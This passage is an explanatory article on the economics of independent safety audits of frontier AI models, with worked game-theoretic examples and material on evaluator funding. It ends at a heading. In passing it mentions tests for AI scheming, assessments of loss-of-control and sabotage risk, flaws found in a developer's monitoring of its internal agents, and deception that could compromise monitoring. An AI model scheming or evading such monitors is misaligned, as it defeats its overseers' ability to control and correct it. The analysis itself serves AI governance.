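# How much independent safety auditing AI developers buy: game-theoretic models and the evidence

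## External safety audits of AI models: what is sold and who pays

An external safety audit of an AI model is an examination of the model or its developer by an outside organisation. The developers discussed here build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. They include OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google and Meta. The outside organisations are evaluators, though some writers call them auditors, assessors or private regulators. They produce external assurance, meaning evidence about safety that does not come from the developer.

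Developers mostly choose for themselves how much of this evidence to accept. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), in early autumn 2026 no law required third-party evaluations, and there was no common standard for how developers and evaluators worked together. A developer's demand for audits therefore involves several decisions: which systems the evaluator may examine, with what access and for how long, what it may publish afterwards, and how much to pay, which is often the smallest part.

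### Evaluation, verification and audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three terms that are often used interchangeably. An evaluation measures or analyses a property of a model, a system or the organisation operating it. A verification checks whether a particular claim is true, such as a developer's report of how much computing power it used in training. In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, then gives assurance that the organisation's information is accurate or that it meets a standard. A frontier AI audit, as the paper defines it, combines evaluation with verification and requires deep, secure access to non-public information. Several of the paper's many authors work for evaluators, which would gain from more auditing.

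Suppose a developer states in its system card (the report it publishes about a model's abilities, risks and tests) that a new model refuses to help make pathogens. An evaluator could send the model several hundred dangerous requests and count the refusals (an evaluation). It could also check that the filter the developer describes is switched on in the version customers use (a verification). An auditor would also ask whether the company runs other versions without the filter, who may approve exceptions, and how well the company guards the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which a thief could run without the filter.

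Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover the whole company to prevent what they call abstraction errors, in which someone draws a conclusion about the company from one of its parts. A developer keeps many models at once, including internal tools with broader permissions than the public product, so an evaluator who assesses the flagship model correctly can still misjudge the company. A finding may also go out of date if the developer relaxes a filter or connects a new tool after the test.

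Buck, who works at the nonprofit Redwood Research, divides the field differently, into generating facts (running the tests) and analysing evidence (judging what the facts, most of which the developer supplies, imply about risk). Buck thinks the two probably need different skills and faults *Frontier AI Auditing*, among other papers, for merging them. An evaluator mainly needs access to the developer's model to generate facts, but needs access to the developer's documents and people to analyse evidence.

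### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits with the same name can deserve very different amounts of trust, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They give their cost estimates "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Length | What the evaluator sees | What can still escape it | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, through queries; some internal documents | Abilities that take skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment | Achievable, with early pilots complete | $300,000–600,000 |
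| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; safety documents; computing records; staff in several departments | Problems in systems outside the sample; secret training runs | Early to mid-2026, given investment | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full; any system, process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
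| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

The levels differ mainly in how much the evaluator takes on trust. At AAL-1, the evaluator accepts the developer's statements largely at face value, and would typically conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the model reliably helps with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the evaluator relies on evidence it has gathered itself, for instance by re-running a sample of the developer's tests, and can catch negligence and cherry-picked results. Audits at AAL-3 and above are meant to catch a developer that lies, and Brundage and colleagues also insist that someone other than the developer pay for an AAL-3 audit. The standard for AAL-4 comes from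 the verification of arms control treaties. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

Evaluators can deliver AAL-1 today. Brundage and colleagues count among the first examples a review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems. AAL-2 is at least partly within reach. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR published a risk assessment in spring 2026 for which it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies used them. That access went well beyond one system, but AAL-2 also calls for re-run tests and interviews across departments. The table's dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4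 assumed that large investments would begin soon. The embedded evaluators whom developers agreed to admit in autumn 2026 are to have employee-like access, which is one of several elements of AAL-3.

### Who the evaluators are and where their money comes from

METR is the nonprofit with the best public accounts. It relies on donations from foundations and individuals, refuses gifts from employees of frontier developers, and earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) records one large early grant of about $17 million, its share of $38 million split with the research organisation RAND. Its tax filing for 2024, on ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* page, shows revenue of $13.6 million, of which 99.7% was contributions and none came from selling services. Expenses were $8.2 million, about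 half of which was pay.

In August 2026, METR announced on its *Updates* page that it had received commitments of around $71 million over the previous six months. That is about five times its 2024 revenue, but donors often spread a commitment over several years, so its yearly budget has probably grown by less. Headcount has risen more slowly still. METR had 20 employees when TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* appeared in early 2024, and fewer than 50 full-time staff by October 2026, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Difficulty hiring may be part of the reason. Barnes, who founded METR, explains in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it has to compete with AI developers for the people it needs.

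CNBC reports that developers have turned to small groups, and it names METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. It describes most such groups as nonprofits. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims their users did not set. The nonprofit SecureBio tests what models can do in biology.

Vals AI, a commercial firm, bills the developers whose models it tests. Its co-founder compares this to a student paying to take the SAT, according to Inc. Russia. Vals began by testing models on legal, financial and programming tasks and now also covers cybersecurity and biosecurity. CNBC reported that it raised $40 million in August 2026 and grew from eight employees to about 30 during the year. The consulting firm Accenture is placing staff from its AI business, Faculty, inside Anthropic to test safeguards. Anthropic pays for this directly, which creates a conflict of interest.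 The largest sums have gone to LMArena, which ranks models by what users prefer and does not primarily test safety. It announced a $150 million funding round and said that paid use of its evaluation service had passed an annualised $30 million within four months of launch (LMArena 2026).

LMArena's funding round was about twice what donors pledged to METR in six months. Equity and grants are different kinds of funding, and two organisations are a small sample. Still, the contrast suggests that developers are more willing to buy tests that help them improve and sell a model than tests that might delay a release, which have depended heavily on donations.

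Government institutes are the third source of evaluations, and public budgets pay for them. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test models before release. The US center, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. In February 2025 it also authorised a private company, Scale AI, to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. The categories also overlap because the UK institute is one of METR's funders.

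The auditing sector is still small compared with the companies it examines. CNBC contrasts evaluators that employ dozens of people with developers that employ thousands and have raised tens of billions of dollars. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes the funding of independent assessors as brittle, because a small organisation can easily come to depend on one developer.

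### What a developer really pays

METR reports in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation from developers for its risk assessments, though they have given it access and free tokens, the units in which they meter use of their models. A paid audit at AAL-1 costs $600,000 or less, which is at most 0.006% of the funds of a company that has raised $10 billion, so developers would already be buying many more audits if money were the main obstacle.

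Giving evaluators access is a greater burden for developers. An evaluator that sees model internals, training records or unreleased products could leak them or have them stolen, and the developer's engineers must spend time setting up the access and answering questions. Theft is a realistic concern. The evaluator METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

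Audits can also delay a model's release. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test the Astra model before release, and that it got four. Under AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators' working conditions, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A developer might resist the longer period because of the revenue it would postpone. If a new model brought in an extra $5 million per business day (an invented figure), waiting 16 more days would postpone $80 million, more than a hundred times the highest fee for an AAL-1 audit. The wait would postpone less revenue if the developer's own final tests filled some of the same days.

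Finally, a developer that buys an audit risks a bad finding. A METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several novel vulnerabilities. A developer that learns of such a flaw must repair it, delay a release or explain why it did neither. If the evaluator may publish, outsiders learn of the flaw too.

Evaluators want access above all, because without it they can test only what any customer can. This partly explains why a nonprofit will work without a fee and accept four days when it needs 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

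### A two-player example

A developer should decide how much access to grant based partly on how hard it expects the evaluator to search for problems, but the evaluator's best level of effort also depends on the access it gets. Game theory is the mathematics of such interdependent decisions. A small example with invented numbers is enough to introduce its basic terms.

The players are a developer and an evaluator. The developer grants wide or narrow access, and the evaluator makes a large or small effort. A payoff is the net value of an outcome to one player.

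With wide access, the developer gains credibility worth 6 and loses 2 to staff time and delay. It loses another 5 on average from bad findings if the evaluator works hard, or 1 if the evaluator works lightly, so its net payoff is 6 − 2 − 5 = −1 or 6 − 2 − 1 = 3. With narrow access, it gains credibility worth 2, loses 1 and has nothing exposed, so its net payoff is 1 however hard the evaluator works.

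Hard work reduces the evaluator's payoff by 2, while light work doesn't reduce it. With wide access, the evaluator's reputation adds 5 to its payoff if it works hard and 1 if it works lightly. With narrow access, reputation adds 1 for hard work and 0 for light work. Each cell below lists the developer's payoff first.

| | Evaluator works hard | Evaluator works lightly |
|---|---|---|
| **Wide access** | −1, 3 | 3, 1 |
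| **Narrow access** | 1, −1 | 1, 0 |

A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given the other player's choice. The developer's best response is narrow access if the evaluator works hard (a payoff of 1 rather than −1) and wide access if the evaluator does light work (3 rather than 1). The evaluator's best response is hard work if access is wide (3 rather than 1) and light work if access is narrow (0 rather than −1).

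An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither player gains by changing their own choice alone. No cell in this table is an equilibrium. If the developer gave wide access and the evaluator worked hard, the developer would switch to narrow access. The evaluator would then ease off, the developer would widen access again, and the evaluator would go back to working hard.

The game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, meaning that each side chooses at random with fixed probabilities. If the evaluator works hard with probability *q*, wide access gives the developer −*q* + 3(1 − *q*) = 3 − 4*q* on average, and narrow access gives 1. The developer is willing to mix only if the two are equal, which requires *q* = 1/2. If the developer grants wide access with probability *p*, hard work gives the evaluator 3*p* − (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1 on average, and light work gives *p*. These are equal at *p*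 = 1/3. So in equilibrium the developer grants wide access a third of the time and the evaluator works hard half the time. The description can be useful even if nobody chooses at random, because *p* can also stand for the share of developers that grant wide access when an evaluator cannot tell in advance which kind it will meet.

So far each player has chosen without seeing the other's choice. In practice, a contract often fixes access before the work begins, so the developer moves first. Backward induction solves such a game by starting from the last move, which is the evaluator's. The evaluator will work hard if access is wide and lightly if access is narrow. The developer can foresee this, so it expects a payoff of −1 from wide access and 1 from narrow access, and it grants narrow access. The evaluator's payoff is then 0.

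Both players would prefer wide access with light work, with payoffs of 3 and 1. They cannot reach this outcome because an evaluator with wide access gains by working hard, even if it promised beforehand to do light work. The table does not include payoffs for customers and the public, who might well be worse off if the evaluator kept that promise.

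## What a developer gains and loses by buying an audit

In the two-player game, the evaluator adjusted its effort to the access it received. The developer's decision is easier to follow if we assume for now that an evaluator always works as hard as its contract promises, although outsiders often cannot check this. The developer knows how likely each audit is to find a problem, and compares what the audit would save or earn with everything it would cost.

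### Why companies buy audits voluntarily

Accounting research has three classic explanations of why companies pay for audits of their accounts: audits let owners monitor managers, give investors information, and insure people against losses.

The monitoring explanation begins with a conflict of interest. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) considers a founder who manages a company and sells part of it. A founder who owns all the shares pays the full price of any perk, such as a grander office. After selling half of them, the founder pays only 50 cents of each dollar spent on perks, and so spends more. Buyers foresee this and offer less for the shares, so the founder bears the loss.

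Suppose the company is worth $100 million, and the founder is about to sell half (these numbers are invented). After the sale, the founder would take perks that cost the company $10 million and are worth $6 million to the founder. Buyers expect this, so they pay $45 million for half of a $90 million company. The founder ends up with $45 million in cash, $45 million in shares and $6 million in perks, or $96 million in all. Suppose instead that the company pays $1 million for an audit that prevents the perks. The company is then worth $99 million, and the founder ends up with $99 million in cash and shares. The audit leaves the founder $3 million better off. If the investors pay the auditor instead, they take $1 million off their offer, and the founder still ends up with $99 million.

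Jensen and Meckling call the owners' spending on such checks monitoring costs. They call a manager's spending to guarantee good behaviour bonding costs, and one of their examples is a contractual promise to have the accounts audited. In their model, it makes no difference which side pays if buyers compete for the shares and estimate the effects correctly.

Managers at an AI developer are probably more tempted by speed than by perks. An executive whose bonus depends on a launch date might cut a safety test short, and the board could not easily tell. An audit of whether staff followed the company's own safety rules would help the board and the shareholders. But the monitoring argument relies on people who can offer a lower price when they expect bad behaviour. The victim of an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have dealt with the developer, and so had no price to lower. The argument can therefore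 explain audits that protect shareholders' money, but it gives little reason to expect audits deep enough to protect everyone else.

The information explanation doesn't require a conflict of interest, since investors who trust the managers completely still make better decisions with reliable figures. Similarly, a bank choosing between two AI models may want to know which one leaks customer data less often but lack the skill to find out. The developer can also learn from an audit, even if nobody else sees the results. Brundage and colleagues argue that developers have a limited ability to anticipate the external risks of their own systems, and report that some have credited outside review with improving their internal tests.

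According to the insurance explanation, investors who lose money after relying on false accounts can try to recover some of it from the auditor, so part of the audit fee works like an insurance premium. This explanation fits AI safety poorly, because most evaluators are too small to pay for a disaster. The $71 million that donors had committed to METR by August 2026 would cover less than 4% of a $2 billion loss. An audit can still protect executives from blame, since it lets them show that they took care. Buyers seem to value this protection. The UK technology ministry's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (DSIT, 2024) found that most customers bought assurance to reduce risks to their reputation, though it studied the much wider market for checking AI systems.

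A developer that buys an audit to protect itself from blame needs a report from a respected evaluator more than it needs a high detection rate (the probability that the evaluator finds a problem that exists). If it wants to learn about its own model instead, it needs the high detection rate and may prefer to keep the report private.

### A release with a hidden flaw

A developer that buys an audit pays a fee, uses staff time and accepts a delay. It also risks leaks and the damage from an adverse finding. A second invented example compares these losses with the gains.

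A developer has finished its own tests and is about to release a model. There is a 10% chance that the model still has a hidden flaw, which would cost the developer $200 million in lost customers and legal claims and would cost outsiders $1.8 billion. The developer can buy a light audit, which costs $3 million and finds the flaw 30% of the time if it exists, or a deep audit, which costs $25 million and finds it 60% of the time. In this first version of the example, the developer repairs any flaw the audit finds, at no cost and without publicity. The losses to the developer and to outsiders might break down as follows.

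| Cost to the developer, $ million | Light audit | Deep audit |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator's fee | 0.5 | 2 |
| Sales lost through delay | 1.5 | 12 |
| Staff time | 0.5 | 5 |
| Expected loss from leaks | 0.5 | 6 |
| **Total** | **3** | **25** |

The delay figures use the earlier assumption of $5 million in revenue per business day. The light audit takes two extra days and the deep one 16, and rivals permanently win 15% of the postponed sales. The deep audit's leak figure is based on a 2% chance of a leak that costs $300 million.

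The light audit catches a flaw in 3% of releases (10% × 30%). This saves the developer 3% of $200 million, or $6 million on average, for a net gain of $3 million. The deep audit catches a flaw in 6% of releases and saves $12 million on average, $13 million less than it costs. Each flaw caught prevents $2 billion of harm to society, including the developer.

| $ million, on average | Light audit | Deep audit |
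|---|---|---|
| Harm to the developer prevented | 6 | 12 |
| Total harm prevented | 60 | 120 |
| Cost of the audit | 3 | 25 |
| **Developer's net gain** | **+3** | **−13** |
| **Society's net gain** | **+57** | **+95** |

The developer buys the light audit, although society would be $38 million better off with the deep one. Moving from light to deep costs $22 million and prevents another $60 million of harm, but the developer would have borne only $6 million of that harm. The gap may be somewhat larger, because when sales move to a rival, society loses less than the developer does.

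Two changes could lead the developer to buy the deep audit instead of the light one. The first is trust revenue, meaning extra sales to customers who value the audit. Without it, the deep audit's net gain is −$13 million and the light audit's is $3 million, so the deep audit becomes the better purchase if it brings in over $16 million more trust revenue than the light one. If customers cannot tell the two audits apart, both bring in the same trust revenue and the developer still buys the light one.

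The developer's choice would also change if it bore more of the harm, for instance through legal liability. Let *s* be its share of the $2 billion. The light audit is then worth 60*s* − 3 to the developer and the deep one 120*s* − 25. These are equal when 60*s* = 22, so the developer would have to bear about 37% of the harm, or $733 million, before it preferred the deep audit. In the example it bears 10%, or $200 million. If its share were below 5%, it would buy no audit.

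### A general result on under-supplied verification

The developer in this example buys too little auditing because most of the harm falls on others. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, derive a similar shortfall for a whole economy. They study companies that deploy AI agents, and their definition of verification includes any checking of what the agents did, whether by outsiders or by the company's own staff. Their result therefore covers much more than external audits of frontier models.

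Each deployer in the model chooses an amount of verification effort, *v*. Its private cost, κ(*v*), rises more and more steeply with effort. The deployers' efforts add up to *V*, and a larger *V* raises *S*, the share of the agents' work that people can afford to check. One deployer's effort helps the others because it produces precedents, tools and safety knowledge they can use.

The harm comes from work that is both unchecked and contrary to what people intended. Its amount is (1 − τ)(1 − *S*)*L*, where *L* is the quantity of agent labour in use and τ is alignment, a number from 0 to 1 for how well the agents' behaviour matches human intentions. Each deployer bears only a fraction, ϑ, of the cost of this harm to society. It adds effort until the cost of a little more equals its own share of the benefit:

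κ′(*v*) = ϑ(1 − τ)*L* × ∂*S*/∂*V*

Here κ′(*v*) is the cost of one more small unit of effort, and ∂*S*/∂*V* is how much that unit raises the share that people can check. A planner acting for everyone would use the same equation with ϑ = 1. Because each extra unit of effort costs more than the last, a smaller ϑ means less effort. Catalini and colleagues therefore conclude that verification is "chronically under-supplied whenever liability is imperfect". In the simplest case, where κ(*v*) = *v*²/2 and ∂*S*/∂*V* is constant, effort is proportional to ϑ, so a deployer that bears 10% of the harm makes 10% of the ideal effort.

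The proof is only a footnote, and Catalini and colleagues leave the full treatment of this part of their theory to a later version. One step is not rigorous. The model has so many deployers that no single one noticeably changes the total, *V*, so, taken literally, each would ignore its effect on the total and make no effort, even if it bore its full share of the harm. The equation makes sense if ϑ also reflects how little of the shared benefit each deployer captures. Stricter liability would not increase the share each captures, so it might raise effort by less than the equation suggests.

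The proof also assumes that a deployer's benefit is always a fraction of society's. This assumption can fail when trust revenue comes from rivals' customers. A developer that could take $30 million of profitable sales from its competitors by buying a $25 million audit would buy it even if the audit never found anything. Developers are more likely to buy too few audits than too many when the main benefit is preventing harm to strangers, but they could buy too many when audits work mainly as advertising.

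Catalini and colleagues also analyse how much one company budgets for verification. The company chooses the budget *B* that minimises

*C*(*B*) + ℓ(1 − τ)(1 − *S*(*B*))*L*

where *C*(*B*) is what it spends and ℓ is the price that it pays for unverified harm through courts, insurers, regulators or its reputation. The best budget rises with ℓ and with the scale of deployment, and falls as alignment improves. The model takes the growth of computing power and the wages of human checkers as given, so it does not capture how a surge in demand for verification would make the experts more expensive.

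A developer that believes its model is safer will buy less auditing. If the chance of a hidden flaw in the earlier example fell from 10% to 4%, the light audit would prevent only $2.4 million of the developer's own losses. That is less than the audit's $3 million cost, so the developer would buy nothing, although society would still gain $21 million from the light audit and $23 million from the deep one. A developer that wrongly believed the chance had fallen to 4% would also buy nothing, even if the true chance were still 10%.

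### What drives and limits demand in practice

*Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance*, by the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, researchers and civil-society groups, finds that regulation, liability or market expectations drive demand. It covers AI in general, not only frontier models. In the developer's calculation, liability raises its share of the harm and market expectations create trust revenue. Regulation can do either, or can remove the option of buying nothing.

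Pratt's *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* summarises the partnership's four reasons why demand has stalled. Regulators' expectations are unclear, companies know little about what independent assurance offers, they worry about exposing proprietary systems, and they have limited knowledge of the risks of new systems. The worry about exposure is about the harm a leak could do. Limited knowledge of the risks has the same effect as the overconfidence described above, because a company that underestimates the chance of a flaw also underestimates what an audit would save.

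DSIT found similar gaps in knowledge when it surveyed 1,347 business leaders in seven industries. Only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their organisation's AI systems complied with existing UK regulations, and 35% were familiar with red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. These results are probably weak evidence about frontier developers, which run their own red teams and write at length about the risks of their models. Concern about exposure and the small share of harm they bear explain their behaviour better than ignorance does. A campaign to explain AI assurance might therefore increase demand among banks and hospitals but hardly affect the companies that build the most capable models.

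Pratt also reports a poll at a workshop on AI assurance in Glasgow, where 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation as a promising way to raise demand and 41% chose greater transparency, such as public registers of AI uses and reports of incidents. Fewer chose promoting insurance or giving legal protection to companies whose systems had passed an independent check. About half of attendees (52%) called low demand one of the biggest gaps in the field. People who attend such a workshop often sell or study assurance, so the poll is weak evidence about what would persuade a developer.

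The Partnership on AI calls insurance "not a ready-made lever" for increasing the use of assurance. Insurers need reliable assessments before they can price AI risks, so for now they are waiting for the assurance market to develop, though they might later help it grow.

DSIT estimated that possible spending on AI assurance in the UK exceeded the market's actual turnover by between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion. That estimate concerns what customers might buy. The gap in the worked example is between what the developer buys and what would be best for everyone, so it could remain even after every willing customer had bought an audit.

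### Mistakes in applying the calculation

A forecaster who counted only fees would value the light audit at 6 − 0.5 = $5.5 million and the deep one at 12 − 2 = $10 million, and would wrongly expect the developer to choose the deep one. A funder who made the same mistake might pay the whole fee for the deep audit, but that would improve the developer's net gain only from −$13 million to −$11 million. Running the audit alongside the developer's own final tests, so that it caused no delay, would help more but still leave a loss of $1 million. With its benefits unchanged, the deep audit would beat the light one only if its total cost fell from $25 million to below $9 million.

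Society's total gain depends on how many flaws developers fix, as well as on how many audits they buy. The calculation assumed that the developer fixes every flaw the auditors find. If it fixed only half of them, society's net gain would fall from $57 million to $27 million for the light audit and from $95 million to $35 million for the deep one. The deep audit's advantage would shrink from $38 million to $8 million, so a legislator might do better to require repairs than to require deeper audits.

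Brundage and colleagues cite tests in which the UK and US government institutes found problems that developers then addressed before release. We can't tell from these cases how often developers fix what evaluators find, because a company has more reason to publicise a flaw it has fixed than one it has left alone.

Repairs also cost money, and the developer weighs that cost against its own losses. Suppose the only reliable repair is to retrain the model, which would cost $300 million and prevent $2 billion of harm. If the developer would lose only $200 million by knowingly releasing the flawed model, it would leave the flaw in place. The audit would then not reduce the developer's losses, however good the evaluator was.

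Publicity can make an audit unattractive even when repairs are free. If the evaluator publishes its findings, and each published flaw costs the developer *X* million dollars in reputation, catching a flaw saves the developer 200 − *X* million dollars instead of 200 million. The light audit catches a flaw in 3% of releases, so it is worth 0.03 × (200 − *X*) − 3 million dollars. The developer therefore prefers no audit when *X* is above 100, and when *X* is above 200 it would rather have an evaluator that finds less.

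## When the evaluator's effort is hidden

In the previous example, the evaluator did everything its contract required. In practice, a contract may specify three weeks of testing, but customers cannot tell whether the testers spent that time inventing new attacks or re-running old ones, and a report of no problems looks the same in both cases. The developer may also not know this when it decides how carefully to do its own safety work.

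### The inspection game

Suppose a developer chooses between careful and careless safety work before a release, and an evaluator chooses whether to work or shirk. Neither sees the other's choice. This is an inspection game, a type of model that researchers have also applied to arms control, tax audits and fare evasion (von Stengel, 2014, *Recursive Inspection Games*).

In this invented example, carelessness saves the developer 4, but the developer loses 20 if it is caught. An evaluator that works detects carelessness 80% of the time. It gives up 1 by working and gains 5 through its reputation when it catches carelessness (a government could also pay for catches). An evaluator that coasts catches nothing and gets 0. If a careless developer meets a working evaluator, the developer gets 4 − 0.8 × 20 = −12 on average and the evaluator gets 0.8 × 5 − 1 = 3. The developer's payoff comes first in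 each cell.

| | Evaluator works | Evaluator coasts |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careless** | −12, 3 | 4, 0 |
| **Developer is careful** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

As in the access game, no cell is an equilibrium. If the evaluator expected the developer to be careless, it would work, so the developer would become careful. The evaluator would then coast, and the developer would become careless again.

The equilibrium is therefore in mixed strategies. If the evaluator works with probability *w*, the developer gets 4 − 16*w* on average from being careless and 0 from being careful. These payoffs are equal at *w* = 1/4. If the developer is careless with probability *c*, the evaluator gets 4*c* − 1 on average from working and 0 from coasting, which are equal at *c* = 1/4. So the evaluator works 25% of the time and the developer is careless 25% of the time.

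In general, let *d* be the detection rate of an evaluator that works, *s* the saving from carelessness, *F* the penalty for a catch, *k* the cost of effort and *r* the evaluator's reward. Then

*w* = *s* / (*dF*) and *c* = *k* / (*dr*)

The developer's penalty and the evaluator's reward each affect only the other side's behaviour. Doubling the penalty to 40 halves the evaluator's effort to 12.5% and leaves carelessness at 25%. If the evaluator kept working 25% of the time, a careless developer would lose 4 on average, so the developer would always be careful. The evaluator would then find nothing and cut its effort until carelessness was worth the risk again. Doubling the evaluator's reward to 10 halves carelessness to 12.5%, because the evaluator now breaks even with half as many catches. Halving the evaluator's costs would do the same.

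| Change | Evaluator works | Developer is careless | Careless and undetected | Chance of carelessness after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 25% | 20% | 21% |
| Penalty doubled | 12.5% | 25% | 22.5% | 23% |
| Reward doubled | 25% | 12.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Detection rate halved | 50% | 50% | 40% | 44% |

The higher penalty leaves the public slightly worse off because more careless releases escape detection. In the last row, narrower access halves the detection rate to 40%, and the developer is careless half the time even though the evaluator works twice as often. Below a detection rate of 20%, working would not be worthwhile for the evaluator even if the developer were certain to be careless (0.2 × 5 = 1), so the evaluator would always coast and the developer would always be careless.

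### How far to trust the penalty result

The result that penalties do not reduce violations is well known. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025) derive it in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, assuming that inspectors detect every crime when they inspect. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) allows inspectors to miss some crimes, and the game still has a single equilibrium, in which both sides randomize between their options.

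Ishikawa and Fontanari then replace the calculating players with people who sometimes copy a more successful peer. In very large populations, crime and inspection cycle endlessly around the equilibrium. In small populations, chance eventually eliminates one of the behaviours. Crime is more likely to die out when penalties are high or barely above the gain from crime than when they are moderate. When inspectors are extremely rare compared with citizens, the size of the penalty again makes no difference.

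The small-population case does not fit frontier developers well, even though there are few of them, because a behaviour that dies out in this model can never return, whereas a developer can cut a corner that none of its rivals is cutting. The simulations are a reason to doubt that penalties have no effect at all, but we cannot use them to estimate how large the effect would be for AI companies.

A simpler objection is that penalties and rewards may rise together. A finding that carries twice the penalty for a developer is probably bigger news and may earn the evaluator more credit. If the penalty and the reward both doubled, effort and carelessness would both fall to 12.5%.

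Higher stakes could also make evaluators more afraid of making a false accusation. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes the cost of false accusations in a similar game between two AI models, one that answers questions and one that decides whether to challenge the answers. Suppose false alarms cost our evaluator an extra 1, on average, whenever it works on the audit of a careful developer. Carelessness would then rise from 25% to 40%, the rate at which the evaluator would break even by working.

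Agarwal and colleagues also found that their game did not settle at its mixed equilibrium, so they had a program keep adjusting both models' rewards during training. This reduced invented answers on programming tests by up to 52%. A legislature would struggle to copy the method because it cannot revise its penalties after every release.

### What a pass tells an outsider

In the original equilibrium, the developer is careless in 25 of every 100 releases. The evaluator works on a quarter of those 25 and detects the carelessness in 80% of that quarter, so it catches five. The other 95 releases pass, and 20 of them are careless. A customer who sees a pass should therefore lower the estimated chance of carelessness from 25% to 20/95, or about 21%.

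If relying on a carelessly tested model would cost the customer $1 million, the pass reduces the expected loss by about $39,000. An evaluator known to have done the work would pass only five of the 25 careless releases, along with all 75 careful ones. The chance that a passing release was careless would then fall to 5/80, or about 6%, and the pass would reduce the expected loss by $187,500. When effort is hidden, customers have little reason to pay extra for a certificate (a public statement of what the evaluator examined and concluded), so the certificate brings in little trust revenue and demand for audits is weak.

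Customers could value a developer's agreement to be audited more than the pass itself. With no evaluator, the developer in this game would always be careless, so the audit prevents three-quarters of the carelessness. It also lowers the developer's average payoff from 4 to 0. The developer will therefore agree to an audit only if customers reward it for doing so, and they will do that only if they believe the evaluator works a quarter of the time. But a rival could hire an evaluator that always coasts and show customers an identical pass.

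### When the evaluator can commit

In this game, caring about safety would not by itself make the evaluator work harder, because the developer chooses without seeing the evaluator's effort and so cannot be influenced by it. The same problem arises in any game where each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models one such game, between a company that must remove people's data from an AI model and an auditor that decides how intensively to inspect it.

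Now suppose the evaluator commits to a level of effort, meaning that it makes a binding choice, visible to the developer, before the developer acts. It commits to working on a randomly chosen 26% of its audits. Carelessness now gives the developer 4 − 16 × 0.26 = −0.16, which is less than the 0 it gets from care, so it is always careful. When the evaluator worked on 25% of its audits but its effort was hidden, a quarter of releases were careless.

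Von Stengel proves a more general version of this result. An inspector that can commit inspects with essentially the same probability as before, but the other side complies with certainty, and its average payoff does not change. In our example, the developer gets 0 in either case, before counting any trust revenue. If customers pay more for a certificate from a committed evaluator, the developer is better off hiring one.

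The evaluator does worse when its effort is visible. Its average payoff falls from 0 to −0.26, because it still spends effort but catches nobody. Von Stengel's inspector benefits from committing because it values compliance itself. A nonprofit with a safety mission may benefit for the same reason, but an evaluator that depends on the reputation it gains from catching developers would need someone to pay for its effort.

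Commitment also reverses the effects of penalties and rewards. Doubling the penalty halves the effort needed for deterrence, to just over 12.5%. Doubling the reward for a catch has no effect, because there are no catches to reward. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) proves a related result for people who claim benefits or loans: when an auditor commits to how often it will check each kind of claim, higher penalties and cheaper audits can only help the auditor and society. The paper assumes that claimants settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the auditor, so there may be no exactly optimal policy. The same is true in our example if an indifferent developer chooses carelessness. An effort of exactly 25% would then fail but any higher effort would work, so there would be no lowest effort that works.

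Commitment is weaker if the evaluator has a fixed number of inspections and the developer can count them. Suppose the evaluator can inspect one of the developer's next four releases and always detects carelessness when it inspects. If the developer is caught, it loses as much as it gains from one careless release, and the game ends. Under von Stengel's formula, the evaluator inspects the first release with probability 1/5. If it has not yet used its inspection, the probability rises to 1/4 for the second release, 1/3 for the third and 1 for the last. The developer is careful until the inspection and careless on every release after it, for an average of 1.2 careless releases out of four. One remedy von Stengel suggests is to agree on an overall frequency of inspections and use a public random draw, so that the developer never sees the inspections run out.

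### Why a developer may not believe the promise

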